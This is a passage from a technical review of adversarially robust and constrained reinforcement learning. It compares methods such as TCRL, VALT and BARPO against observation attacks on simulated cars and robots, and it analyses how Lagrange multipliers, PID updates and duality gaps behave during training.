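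TCRL also places two constraints on the rewards the agent receives under attack. The first limits the correlation between rewards at nearby steps, to make it harder for an attacker to learn the reward function from past rewards. The second limits how much the entropy of the binned distribution of recent rewards may change from one step to the next. Each constraint has its own dual variable, in addition to the one for cost.

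The reason for the correlation limit is doubtful. Successive rewards are naturally similar when a robot moves smoothly, so the limit may discourage good behaviour. The attacker in the experiments also uses the agent's own critics and doesn't need to learn from past rewards.

Xu and colleagues compared TCRL with Liu and colleagues' training under the maximum-cost attack. They tested a ball and a car in the running and circling tasks. The table gives average costs under that attack and the gradual attack.

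| Task | Maximum-cost attack, Liu's method | Maximum-cost attack, TCRL | Gradual attack, Liu's method | Gradual attack, TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circling | 8.6 | 15.6 | 25.3 | 3.8 |
| Ball, running | 4.6 | 6.6 | 29.3 | 1.6 |
| Car, circling | 2.7 | 7.6 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Car, running | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

Under the gradual attack, TCRL did much better than Liu and colleagues' method with the ball, but the two performed similarly with the car. Liu and colleagues' method had the lower cost under the maximum-cost attack in every task. As with the driving defences, each method did best against the kind of attack it was designed for.

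The headline claim that TCRL reduces cost "by up to 190.77 times" comes from the running car, whose cost was 34.52 after training with random noise and 0.18 with TCRL. The figure is the difference between these costs divided by TCRL's cost. The reduction is 99.5%. TCRL's cost was about half that of Liu and colleagues' method, which was already far below the limit of 5.

The gradual attack was also weaker than its name, "worst-case temporal-coupled", suggests. Against TCRL, the maximum-cost attack did more harm in all four tasks. The gradual attacker tries to lower the reward and raise the cost together, and these aims conflict when unsafe behaviour earns more reward. For the running car, TCRL's reward rose under the gradual attack, from 760 to 900. That figure is hard to explain, because an undefended car under the maximum-cost attack earned only 882, with a cost of 282.

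Removing parts of TCRL shows that its safety comes from the cost estimate. Without it, the running ball's cost under the gradual attack rose from 1.6 to 27.6. Without the two reward constraints, costs stayed low in every task and fell to zero in two, but rewards were 51 to 155 points lower. Xu and colleagues didn't test a penalty or limit on policy shift, so their experiments don't show how well either would work against gradual attacks.

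### Training on the return under attack

A second alternative to bounding policy shift is to maximise the return the agent earns while an attacker tries to reduce it. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* illustrates the reason with two bridges across a valley, one short and narrow, the other long and wide. The short bridge is better when the agent can see clearly, but the wide one is safer in fog. Limiting policy shift makes the agent walk more steadily on whichever bridge it uses. Training on the attacked return can also teach it to choose the wide bridge.

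The earlier approach alternates between training the agent against a fixed attacker and training the attacker against a fixed agent. This roughly doubles the number of environment steps. It also rules out ordinary use of a replay buffer, because the attacker has to learn from the current agent's behaviour, not an older version's.

The 2025 method, virtual alternative training (VALT), calculates the attack instead of training an attacker. The attacker's gain is exactly the agent's loss, so the attacker's value function is the agent's with the sign reversed. A critic that estimates the agent's attacked return is therefore enough to calculate the attack.

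Let V(s, s̃) be the estimated return if the true state is s and the agent acts as if it were s̃. VALT assumes a softly constrained attacker, which chooses a probability ν for each false reading so as to minimise

average of V(s, s̃) + α D(ν‖p).

The distribution p treats all permitted readings as equally likely, and D measures how far the attacker departs from it. If D is the KL divergence, the solution is

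ν(s̃|s) ∝ p(s̃|s) exp(−V(s, s̃)/α).

For example, suppose three false readings would leave the agent with returns of 10, 9 and 5. The attacker chooses the reading with a return of 5 98% of the time at α = 1 and 55% of the time at α = 5. As α grows, the attacker's choices approach random noise. The designer can therefore adjust α to train against anything between sensor noise and a determined attacker.

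The critic's target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state under this attacker. Stored transitions remain usable because the environment responds to an action the same way whether or not a false reading prompted it. One version of VALT trains a network to imitate the formula for ν. The other uses a gradient search to find the worst reading, gives it extra probability and spreads the rest evenly. In the three-reading example, with an extra probability of 0.3, the next state's value would be 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.1.

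The data still come from a different distribution than the attack would produce. To save computation, the worst-reading version collects experience under random noise instead of under its own attacker. Training on half true and half false readings generally worked well, although the HalfCheetah agents were trained only on false ones. On the four-legged Ant robot, the network version failed when all the readings were false, because it became too pessimistic.

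The table compares methods built on SAC. Each cell gives the median agent's total reward without an attack, then the lowest average under eight attacks.

| Task | SAC | Fixed penalty | Alternating training | VALT, worst reading | VALT, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10,985 / −51 | 6,350 / 2,026 | 7,487 / 1,823 | 6,027 / 4,647 | 5,881 / 3,584 |
| Hopper | 3,199 / 2,979 | 3,237 / 2,947 | 3,359 / 3,198 | 3,297 / 3,212 | 3,228 / 2,986 |
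| Walker2d | 5,866 / 337 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 3,493 / 1,343 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 5,604 / 4,981 |
| Ant | 6,583 / −1,953 | 6,790 / 68 | 6,351 / −354 | 6,332 / 1,487 | 6,719 / 2,757 |

VALT's advantage under attack was large on HalfCheetah and Ant. On Hopper, even plain SAC was robust. On Walker2d, the fixed penalty did best, and the network version of VALT came close. VALT needed 1 million steps of experience on HalfCheetah and 3 million on Ant, compared with 6 million and 13 million for alternating training.

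These results only partly compare training on attacked return with penalizing policy shift, because both versions of VALT also included the penalty on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. They trained on attacked return without the penalty only on Walker2d, where the penalty alone did best. The evidence supports adding attacked return to the penalty more strongly than replacing the penalty.

VALT's critic is also useful to an attacker. Against both versions on Ant and the worst-reading version on HalfCheetah, a simple gradient search using the agent's own critic did more harm than any of the other seven attacks, including those trained by reinforcement learning. The trained agent doesn't need its critic to act, so a designer could at least keep the critic private.

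### Robust policies with poor returns

Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, ask why training on attacked return often produces agents that do badly when nobody attacks them. They start from a setting where this shouldn't happen, because the attacker may only show false states that have the same best action as the true one. A policy that always takes the best action can't be misled in this setting, so it has the highest return with or without an attack.

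This assumption removes the hardest cases. For example, near the distance at which a car should start to brake, a tiny change to the observation can alter the best action, so the permitted attacks must shrink to nothing there. The assumption also excludes Zhang and colleagues' three-state example, in which robustness and return conflict.

Even when the two goals have the same best policy, training may not find it. Gradient methods stop at a stationary policy, one that no small change improves. Li and colleagues report that ordinary training tends to stop at policies with high returns but little robustness, while training against the strongest attacker tends to stop at robust policies with low returns. They prove that this happens in one small decision process, where the robust stationary policy exceeds the worst possible return by less than half as much as the ordinary one does.

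They attribute the low returns to the way the strongest attacker changes the training landscape, which is the return as a function of the policy's parameters. For example, false readings hardly matter to a robot that stands still. Its first unsteady steps would raise its return on true observations, but they would also let an attacker topple it, lowering its attacked return. A skilled gait might be both fast and steady, but the robot has to get through the unsteady stage first. Gradient training follows the local slope, so the initial drop in attacked return keeps the robot standing still, with a policy that Li and colleagues call "sticky".

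The first two columns of results below are theirs. The last column shows PPO with a fixed penalty on policy shift and comes from the VALT experiments, which used the same attack limits. Each cell gives the reward without an attack, then the lowest average reward under attack.

| Task | Ordinary training | Training against the strongest attacker | PPO with a fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,617 / 1,528 |
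| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,323 / 281 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 5,613 / 2,839 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,543 / 3,196 |

Training against the strongest attacker cut the reward without an attack by 32% to 72%. But it raised the worst reward under attack in every task, so the agents hadn't become steady merely by doing nothing. Li and colleagues measure robustness as the proportion of reward that an attack removes, and on Ant this was only about 3%. This measure makes weak policies look better than they are, because a robot that earns little reward has little for an attack to remove.

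The comparison with the fixed penalty is less controlled because the attackers and implementations differ. Still, the penalised agents earned higher returns in all four tasks without an attack and in three under attack. Penalising policy shift thus appears to have produced higher attacked return than a method designed to maximise it. Li and colleagues' explanation would account for this. The penalised agent learns from true observations, so it can become good at the task while the penalty limits its response to false ones.

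Their remedy, BARPO, adjusts the attacker's strength during training and mixes in ordinary training on true observations. A weaker attacker makes the unsteady stage less harmful, so the policy can improve without permanently leaving the robust region. Li and colleagues report that BARPO consistently outperformed training against the strongest attacker, both with and without attacks. The VALT results also suggest that the loss of return can be avoided, since VALT's softer attacker left rewards on Ant and Walker2d close to those of plain SAC.

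### Unforeseen goals and small fatal errors

The best argument for bounding policy shift is that the designer doesn't have to predict what the attacker wants, because a policy whose actions barely change is hard to steer towards any goal. Suppose instead that a car was trained to keep collisions below a limit, and an attacker wants it to miss its exit or stop in a tunnel. Neither outcome involves a collision, so the limit offers no direct protection.

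Liu and colleagues prove a bound on cost that supports this argument. If D is an upper limit on the total variation shift in any state, an attack can raise the expected discounted cost of a policy by at most

2DC [1/(1 − γ) + 4γD/(1 − γ)²] [p + γ/(1 − γ)],

where C is the largest cost of a single step and p is the highest probability, over all states and actions, of entering an unsafe state at the next step. The bound holds for any cost signal with the same C and p, including one that the designer never thought of.

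In practice, this bound is as loose as the earlier theorem about lost value. With their discount factor of 0.995, C = 1 and p = 1, keeping the added cost below 5 requires a shift of less than about 0.00006 in every state. The argument that limiting the shift protects against attacks with unforeseen goals therefore rests mostly on the plausible idea that a steadier policy is harder to exploit. Liu and colleagues' results give this argument some support. Agents trained under the maximum-cost attack had higher costs under the maximum-reward attack in all six tasks, even though the two attacks have closely related goals.

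A cost limit also needs a signal that records every kind of harm that matters. A limit on policy shift needs no such signal.

The best argument for directly limiting harm comes from cases like the earlier braking example, where a change of 1 m/s² caused a crash and a change of 2.6 m/s² did no harm. A limit on shift strict enough to prevent the crash would also rule out the harmless change, and would make the car slower to respond to true readings everywhere. A limit on attacked cost could rule out the change that caused the crash while still allowing the larger, harmless one.

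## How the dual variable behaves in training

A limit on policy shift, collision risk or attacked cost works only if its dual variable λ settles near a suitable value during training. The earlier one-variable example shows when this fails. A policy of strength x has a return of 2x − x² and a shift of x². With a shift threshold of 0.25, the solution is x = 0.5 and λ = 1.

### Overshoot with an instant response

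Suppose the policy adapts fully to each new λ, so that x = 1/(1 + λ). With a dual step size ν₂, the update is

λ ← [λ + ν₂ (1/(1 + λ)² − 0.25)]₊.

Near the solution, raising λ by a small amount lowers the shift by a quarter of that amount, so each update multiplies the error in λ by 1 − 0.25ν₂, where ν₂ is the step size. With a step size of 1, each update removes a quarter of the error. With a step size between 4 and 8, the multiplier is negative, so λ alternates above and below its solution of 1 as it gets closer. With a step size above 8, λ does not converge.

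With a step size of 10, λ eventually alternates between about 0.6 and 2, and the shift alternates between about 0.39 and 0.11. The two shifts average exactly the threshold of 0.25 because λ returns to its starting value after each cycle, which requires the violation and the slack to cancel. On a smoothed training curve, the policy would therefore appear to meet its limit, even though every second policy exceeds it by more than 50%.

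These figures hold only close to the solution. The first update from λ = 0 adds 0.75ν₂, so any step size above 4/3 overshoots immediately.

### Overshoot with a slow actor

A real actor takes small gradient steps instead of jumping to its best response:

x ← x + ν₁ (2 − 2x − 2λx).

The table shows a run that starts at x = 1 and λ = 0, with ν₁ = 0.01 and ν₂ = 1. If x responded instantly to λ, this dual step size would be safe.

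| Update | λ | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 4.57 | 0.26 |
| 28 | 2.46 | 0.08 |
| 46 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 55 | 0.003 | 0.25 |
| 68 | 0.77 | 0.34 |

λ keeps rising for as long as the shift is above the limit, even though the policy is already improving. By the time the shift reaches the limit, λ is more than four times too large and pushes the shift down to a third of what the limit allows. λ then falls to zero, and the policy breaks the limit again.

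Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain this behaviour with control theory. The usual dual update is integral control, which means λ is a running total of past violations. When the violations oscillate steadily, λ lags a quarter of a cycle behind them. They observed this lag in a simulated four-legged robot whose safety cost and λ oscillated throughout training.

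In the example, small errors oscillate if the dual step size is more than about four times the actor's, here 0.04. The oscillations then shrink by about 2% per update, a rate that depends only on the actor. A larger dual step therefore doesn't make training settle sooner, but it makes the policy swing less and λ swing more. Stooke and colleagues found the same trade-off when they raised the dual learning rate. The oscillations in cost shrank and eventually disappeared, but λ jumped between extremes and the return fell.

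The factor of four comes from the curvature of this example, so it can't be used as a rule for neural networks. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes these methods as sensitive to the relative sizes of the two steps.

### Moving attacks and moving targets

Robust training adds delays that the example leaves out. One arises because the attack changes with the policy. Suppose a car overreacts to false speeds, and training corrects this by making it rely more on distances. The attack search then switches to false distances, and the measured shift jumps although the policy has barely changed. The search can also miss the worst reading, in which case λ falls when it shouldn't and has to rise again later.

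IGCARL's attacker has to learn, which is slower still. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* identifies changing attacks as a cause of unstable training and presents its two limits as a remedy. The limits may well help, but they also add two dual variables that respond to the attacker. If the attacker is weak for a while, both variables can fall, leaving the car poorly prepared when the attacker improves.

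The critic can cause another delay. COR-AC subtracts λ times the shift inside the critic's target, so every change in λ changes the values the critic has to learn. If λ rises from 4 to 5 while the shift term averages 0.05 in every state, and the discount factor is 0.95, the correct estimates all fall by 0.95. The target network moves 0.5% of the way toward the critic's weights per update, so even a critic that matched its target would need roughly 2,800 updates to make half of this adjustment.

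IGCARL's critic learns from rewards alone, so a new λ takes effect in the actor's next update without making the critic out of date. Stooke and colleagues train separate critics for reward and cost because λ may change quickly, and this also keeps the critics from going out of date. COR-AC could do the same by adding a second critic that estimates discounted future shift. The actor could then combine the two estimates using the current λ, and COR-AC would keep its incentive to avoid traffic where the car is easy to mislead.

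### Tight and unreachable thresholds

A tight threshold needs a large λ. In the example, λ = 1/√ε − 1, which is 1 for a threshold of 0.25 but 99 for COR-AC's threshold of 0.0001. (The example's shift has different units from COR-AC's, so 99 is only an illustration.)

A large λ makes the actor's gradient large. In the example, with λ fixed, each actor step multiplies the error in x by 1 − 2ν₁(1 + λ). The actor converges for any step size ν₁ below 0.5 when λ is 1, but needs one below 0.01 when λ is 99. Stooke and colleagues solve this by dividing the actor's whole objective by 1 + λ, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The factor in the example then becomes 1 − 2ν₁ for any λ.

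The dual step size also becomes harder to choose, because no constant value suits both the start of training and the stage when λ is near 99. At that stage, raising λ by 1 lowers the shift by only two millionths. A step size of 500,000 would correct a small error there in one update, but it would raise λ from 0 to about 500,000 at the start of training.

If the policy can't meet the limit, λ keeps rising. A constant policy always meets a limit on policy shift, but IGCARL's limit on collision risk may be impossible to meet because the attacker's critic includes randomness bonuses. λ would then grow throughout training, and the return would have less and less weight relative to the constraint.

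Even a temporary violation can leave λ too high for a long time, because COR-AC's shift can exceed the limit of 0.0001 by any amount but can never fall more than 0.0001 below it. With plain gradient steps, one batch with an average shift of 0.01 raises λ as much as 99 batches with no shift would lower it.

### What the published learning rates imply

COR-AC and IGCARL use the same learning rates for the actor and critic but quite different ones for λ. The effect of λ's learning rate also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns a gradient into a step. A plain gradient step changes λ by the learning rate times the violation. The Adam optimiser divides by a running measure of the gradient's recent size, so a steady violation, whether large or tiny, moves λ by about the learning rate each step.

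The lower rows of the table assume a steady shift of twice the threshold.

| | COR-AC | IGCARL |
|---|---|---|
| Critic learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Actor learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Dual learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| Threshold | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Rise in λ per update, plain step | 0.00000005 | 0.0000005 |
| Rise in λ per update, Adam | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| Updates to raise λ by 1, plain step | 20 million | 2 million |
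| Updates to raise λ by 1, Adam | 2,000 | 20,000 |

With plain gradient steps, IGCARL's dual variable λ moves ten times as fast as COR-AC's, but with Adam it moves ten times as slowly. Reproducing either method therefore requires matching both the optimiser and the learning rate for λ.

Plain steps at COR-AC's settings would leave λ close to its starting value unless the shift were far above the threshold or training extremely long. The method would then amount to a fixed penalty weighted by the initial λ. He et al. did get the shift below the threshold, perhaps because λ moved much faster than this, because it started high, or because the policy became nearly certain for other reasons. A plot of λ would distinguish these cases.

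Adam can keep taking almost full steps in λ until the violation changes sign, which encourages overshoot. After one unusually large violation, its running estimate of gradient size stays high, so λ responds slowly for a while. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) uses Adam for the multiplier and sets no upper bound, so the update would let λ keep growing if the limit were unreachable.

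Dividing the constraint by its threshold makes plain gradient steps easier to interpret. The update then uses C/ε − 1, which equals 1 when the shift is twice the limit. At that shift and a dual rate of 0.0005, both optimisers would initially move the rescaled λ by 0.0005 per update. The rescaled λ has the same effect as the original at ε times its value.

According to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), convergence theory calls for the critic to learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest, so that the faster parts have almost settled relative to the slower ones. IGCARL's learning rates follow this order, but COR-AC's don't, because its multiplier's rate is five times its policy's. The theory doesn't strictly cover either method, because it requires the rates to shrink over time and the ratios between them to approach zero.

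### Adding proportional and derivative terms

Stooke and colleagues replace the running total with a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, a standard device in engineering. Write C for the constrained quantity and I for the running total of C − ε, cut off at zero. Then

λ = [K_P (C − ε) + K_I I + K_D max(0, C − C_previous)]₊.

The proportional term responds to the current violation and disappears as soon as the violation does. The derivative term responds when C is rising, even if C is still within the limit. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the usual update.

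In the slow-actor example, adding a K_P of 16 while keeping K_I at 1 nearly eliminates the oscillation. The shift drops below the limit after about ten updates and never goes below about 0.23, compared with 0.08 without K_P. The drawback is that λ jumps to almost 13 on the first update.

Stooke and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. In four environments, with four runs per setting, adding a proportional term reduced the total violation during training for all but the fastest integral rates. The robots kept high returns over a wide range of K_I. In a separate test, the derivative term prevented the cost from overshooting its limit.

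*Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a competing method, however, found no significant difference between PID and ordinary updates, even after considerable tuning. In a car navigation task, PID reduced the average safety cost from 16.65 to 13.72, but the 99th-percentile cost rose from 64 to 83.

*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) compared the two updates on four simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. Each table cell gives the best return within the limit, followed by the percentage of time steps that violated the limit after the agent first reached it.

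| Task | Ordinary update | Proportional–integral update |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 / 44.7% | 47.82 / 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 / 47.3% | Never reached the limit |
| Button | 5.23 / 24.4% | 4.17 / 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 / 20.8% | 3.63 / 2.2% |

Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control needs careful tuning for each task. Their test is weak evidence about the proportional term, though, because they tried only one setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001. By their formulas, a cost of 50 adds 0.875 to λ at each ordinary update, which has a step size of 0.035, while the integral term adds only 0.0025. The controller may have failed on the Goal task because it was 350 times slower, and that alone could explain much of its smoother λ.

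*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates the disturbances acting on the cost so that λ can compensate for them. Ordinary and PID updates are special cases of its controller. The paper reports less oscillation, but all of its tests were in simulation.

These remedies matter less for policy shift than for collisions. A robot that breaks a cost limit may damage itself, so Stooke and colleagues count every violation during training. COR-AC can exceed its shift limit in training without such harm, because it attacks stored observations and the simulated car never acts on the altered versions. A designer can therefore let λ oscillate early on, as long as the final policy is good and doesn't depend on where in the cycle training stopped.

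### Limiting how far λ can rise

*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) reports that the integral term, a running total of violations, grows rapidly when the constraint is tight and the initial policy is unsafe. To limit this, it replaces the total with a weighted average of recent violations, so old violations gradually stop counting.

However, this introduces a permanent error. Once training settles, the average equals the current violation, so λ can stay above zero only if some violation remains. In the one-variable example, if K_P and K_I add up to 4, the policy settles at a shift of about 0.40 instead of 0.25. Stooke and colleagues keep the full integral term for this reason.

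A cap on λ is simpler. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests eight fixed values from 0.3 to 1,000 and sets the cap at the largest one that keeps the average return above 75% of its level at λ = 0. In one task no value passed, and the researchers used 0.3 because it came closest. A cap preserves some return when the limit is unreachable, but once λ reaches the cap, nothing enforces the limit.

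### Training for many values of λ at once

The feedback loop disappears if λ doesn't respond to violations during training. *Dual Variable Actor-Critic for Adaptive Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Lee, Heo and colleagues, gives the policy and its critics λ as an extra input and draws a new value at random for each episode. A single network can then act cautiously or boldly, depending on the λ it receives.

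After training, a binary search finds the λ that meets the required cost limit. This works because the expected cost of the best policy provably never rises as λ increases. Ten halvings of the initial range, 0 to 100, narrow λ down to within 0.1.

The tests used simulated navigation and a small wheeled robot. Compared with a naive choice of λ, searching for λ reduced cost by 9% in crowded environments and increased reward by 6% in sparse ones. The search uses a critic's estimate of cost, so it would choose too small a λ if the critic underestimated cost.

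This approach would suit a limit on policy shift, because the designer can measure the shift by attacking the finished policy at each candidate λ. The designer could also change the threshold later with little extra computation. However, one network has to learn a range of behaviours, and the proof assumes that it has found the best policy for every λ. If the measured shift rises at some point as λ increases, a binary search can give the wrong answer.

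Finding the weight automatically may also improve return, besides saving a search. Spoor and colleagues tried 25 fixed values of λ on each task, with ten training runs per value. The best value differed between tasks, and return fell quickly when λ was larger. An automatically updated λ matched the best fixed value on two tasks and earned a higher return on the other two. They attribute this to λ starting near zero, which lets the agent learn the task before the limit takes effect.

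### When the dual problem has a different answer

All these methods look for the best policy at a given λ and then for the right λ. If there is a duality gap, even perfect training can miss the best policy that stays within the limit.

Spoor and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Paternain and colleagues that ordinary constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap. Lee and colleagues note that this requires Slater's condition, meaning that some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit. The result also depends on each state and action having a fixed cost. Return and total cost are then both linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state, so blending two policies can produce any combination of return and cost between theirs. The best return is therefore a concave function of the threshold, and each threshold has a λ that gives the correct value.

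*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a duality gap can appear when the dynamics are uncertain. Its counterexample has two states. The agent earns the main reward in the first state and another reward, which must reach a minimum, in the second. From the first state, the agent can stay or try to leave, but an attempt to leave fails with an uncertain probability p. The second state always leads back to the first.

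The main reward is lowest when attempts always succeed, and the second reward is lowest when they often fail. A robust policy must prepare for both cases, even though p can't be high and low at once. Suppose p ranges from 0 to 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9. A policy that tries to leave half the time guarantees a main reward of 6.90 and a second reward of 1.84. If the second reward must be at least 1.84, no policy that uses fixed probabilities in each state can guarantee a higher main reward. The dual problem, however, has a value of 7.20. At the λ that solves it, about 1.53, always trying to leave and never trying are equally good, and both score better than trying half the time, which isn't the best choice at any λ.

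(The published definition subtracts the dual value from the constrained one, which would make the gap negative. The theorem evidently refers to its size.)

A designer could close this gap by having the agent choose randomly before each episode whether to always try or never try. With suitable odds, this guarantees 7.20. Ma and colleagues mention another proof that the gap is zero when a different set of policies is allowed. They also note that a gap doesn't rule out convergence to the right policy.

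Ma and colleagues' own algorithm, RRPO, has no dual variable. It adapts an earlier method, CRPO, which improves the return while all limits hold and otherwise works to reduce a violation. In the one-variable example, such a method would raise x to 0.5 and then hover around it, with no accumulated λ to cause a large overshoot. Ma and colleagues prove that RRPO approaches the best policy within the limits under certain conditions. In a grid world and a simple car-control task with uncertain dynamics, RRPO met limits that CRPO could violate.

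Neither theorem shows that the constrained problem and its dual have the same value when the constraint limits policy shift. Paternain and colleagues' theorem covers costs fixed in advance, but the shift in a state depends on the policy's action probabilities there and at the false observation. Ma and colleagues' theorem covers uncertain dynamics, but an observation attack does not change the dynamics. COR-AC's derivation moves from the constrained problem to its dual without showing that the two values are equal.

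A duality gap can arise even in a simple case. Suppose a manoeuvre succeeds only if the policy makes four correct decisions in a row, each with probability x, so the return is x⁴, and suppose the shift is x². If the shift may not exceed 0.25, the best return is 0.0625, at x = 0.5. The dual problem gives 0.25 at λ = 1, where x = 0 and x = 1 are equally good and both beat x = 0.5. Using x = 1 in a quarter of episodes and x = 0 in the rest would achieve a return of 0.25 with an average shift of 0.25, but the policy would be completely exposed in a quarter of its episodes, which the designer would want the limit to prevent.

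### What to log and what to vary

λ and the measured shift belong on the same plot, without smoothing. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) includes a useful example, in which a multiplier keeps a robot's policy close to the behaviour in its training data. λ quickly rises above 1 while the two differ widely, then settles around 0.3 as they become more alike.

Other patterns point to particular faults:

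| Pattern | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| λ and the shift oscillate, with λ a quarter of a cycle behind | λ changes too fast for the actor | A lower dual rate or a proportional term |
| λ barely leaves its starting value while the shift is too high | The violation is tiny in absolute terms | Divide the constraint by its threshold |
| λ keeps rising and the shift doesn't fall | The limit is unreachable, or the actor receives no gradient from it | Check the gradient, then loosen the limit |
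| λ stays at zero | The limit has no effect, or the attack is too weak | A stronger attack, then a tighter limit |
| The shift suddenly jumps while λ is steady | The attack has found a new weakness | More search steps and several starting points |
| The shift is near zero and the return is poor | The policy ignores its observations | Compare it with the best constant policy |

Logging the sizes of the return gradient and the λ-weighted shift gradient would show which one dominates the actor's updates. If the policy outputs probabilities, its entropy is also worth logging, because the measured shift depends partly on how random the policy is.

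The dual learning rate and the initial λ are the first settings to vary, in factors of ten. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, in the documentation of the widely used OmniSafe software library, large values of either can lead to low reward and small ones to violations. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) also found training sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate. Changing the reward scale has a similar effect, because λ has to change in proportion. Stooke and colleagues remove most of this sensitivity by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. With that correction, training was almost unchanged when they multiplied all rewards by 0.1 or 10.

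Training at several thresholds shows how much the limit lowers the return. It also provides a check on λ, which should roughly equal the gain in return per unit increase in the threshold. For a threshold as small as COR-AC's, the gain may be too small to measure. If λ is 100, doubling the threshold should raise the return by only about 0.01.

Two further runs are worth doing. Retraining with λ fixed at its final value tests whether adjusting λ during training helped or only found a good weight. Attacking several late checkpoints with a search that training didn't use tests whether the final policy is typical. Keeping only the checkpoint with the best return among those that met the limit tends to select one whose shift the training attack underestimated.
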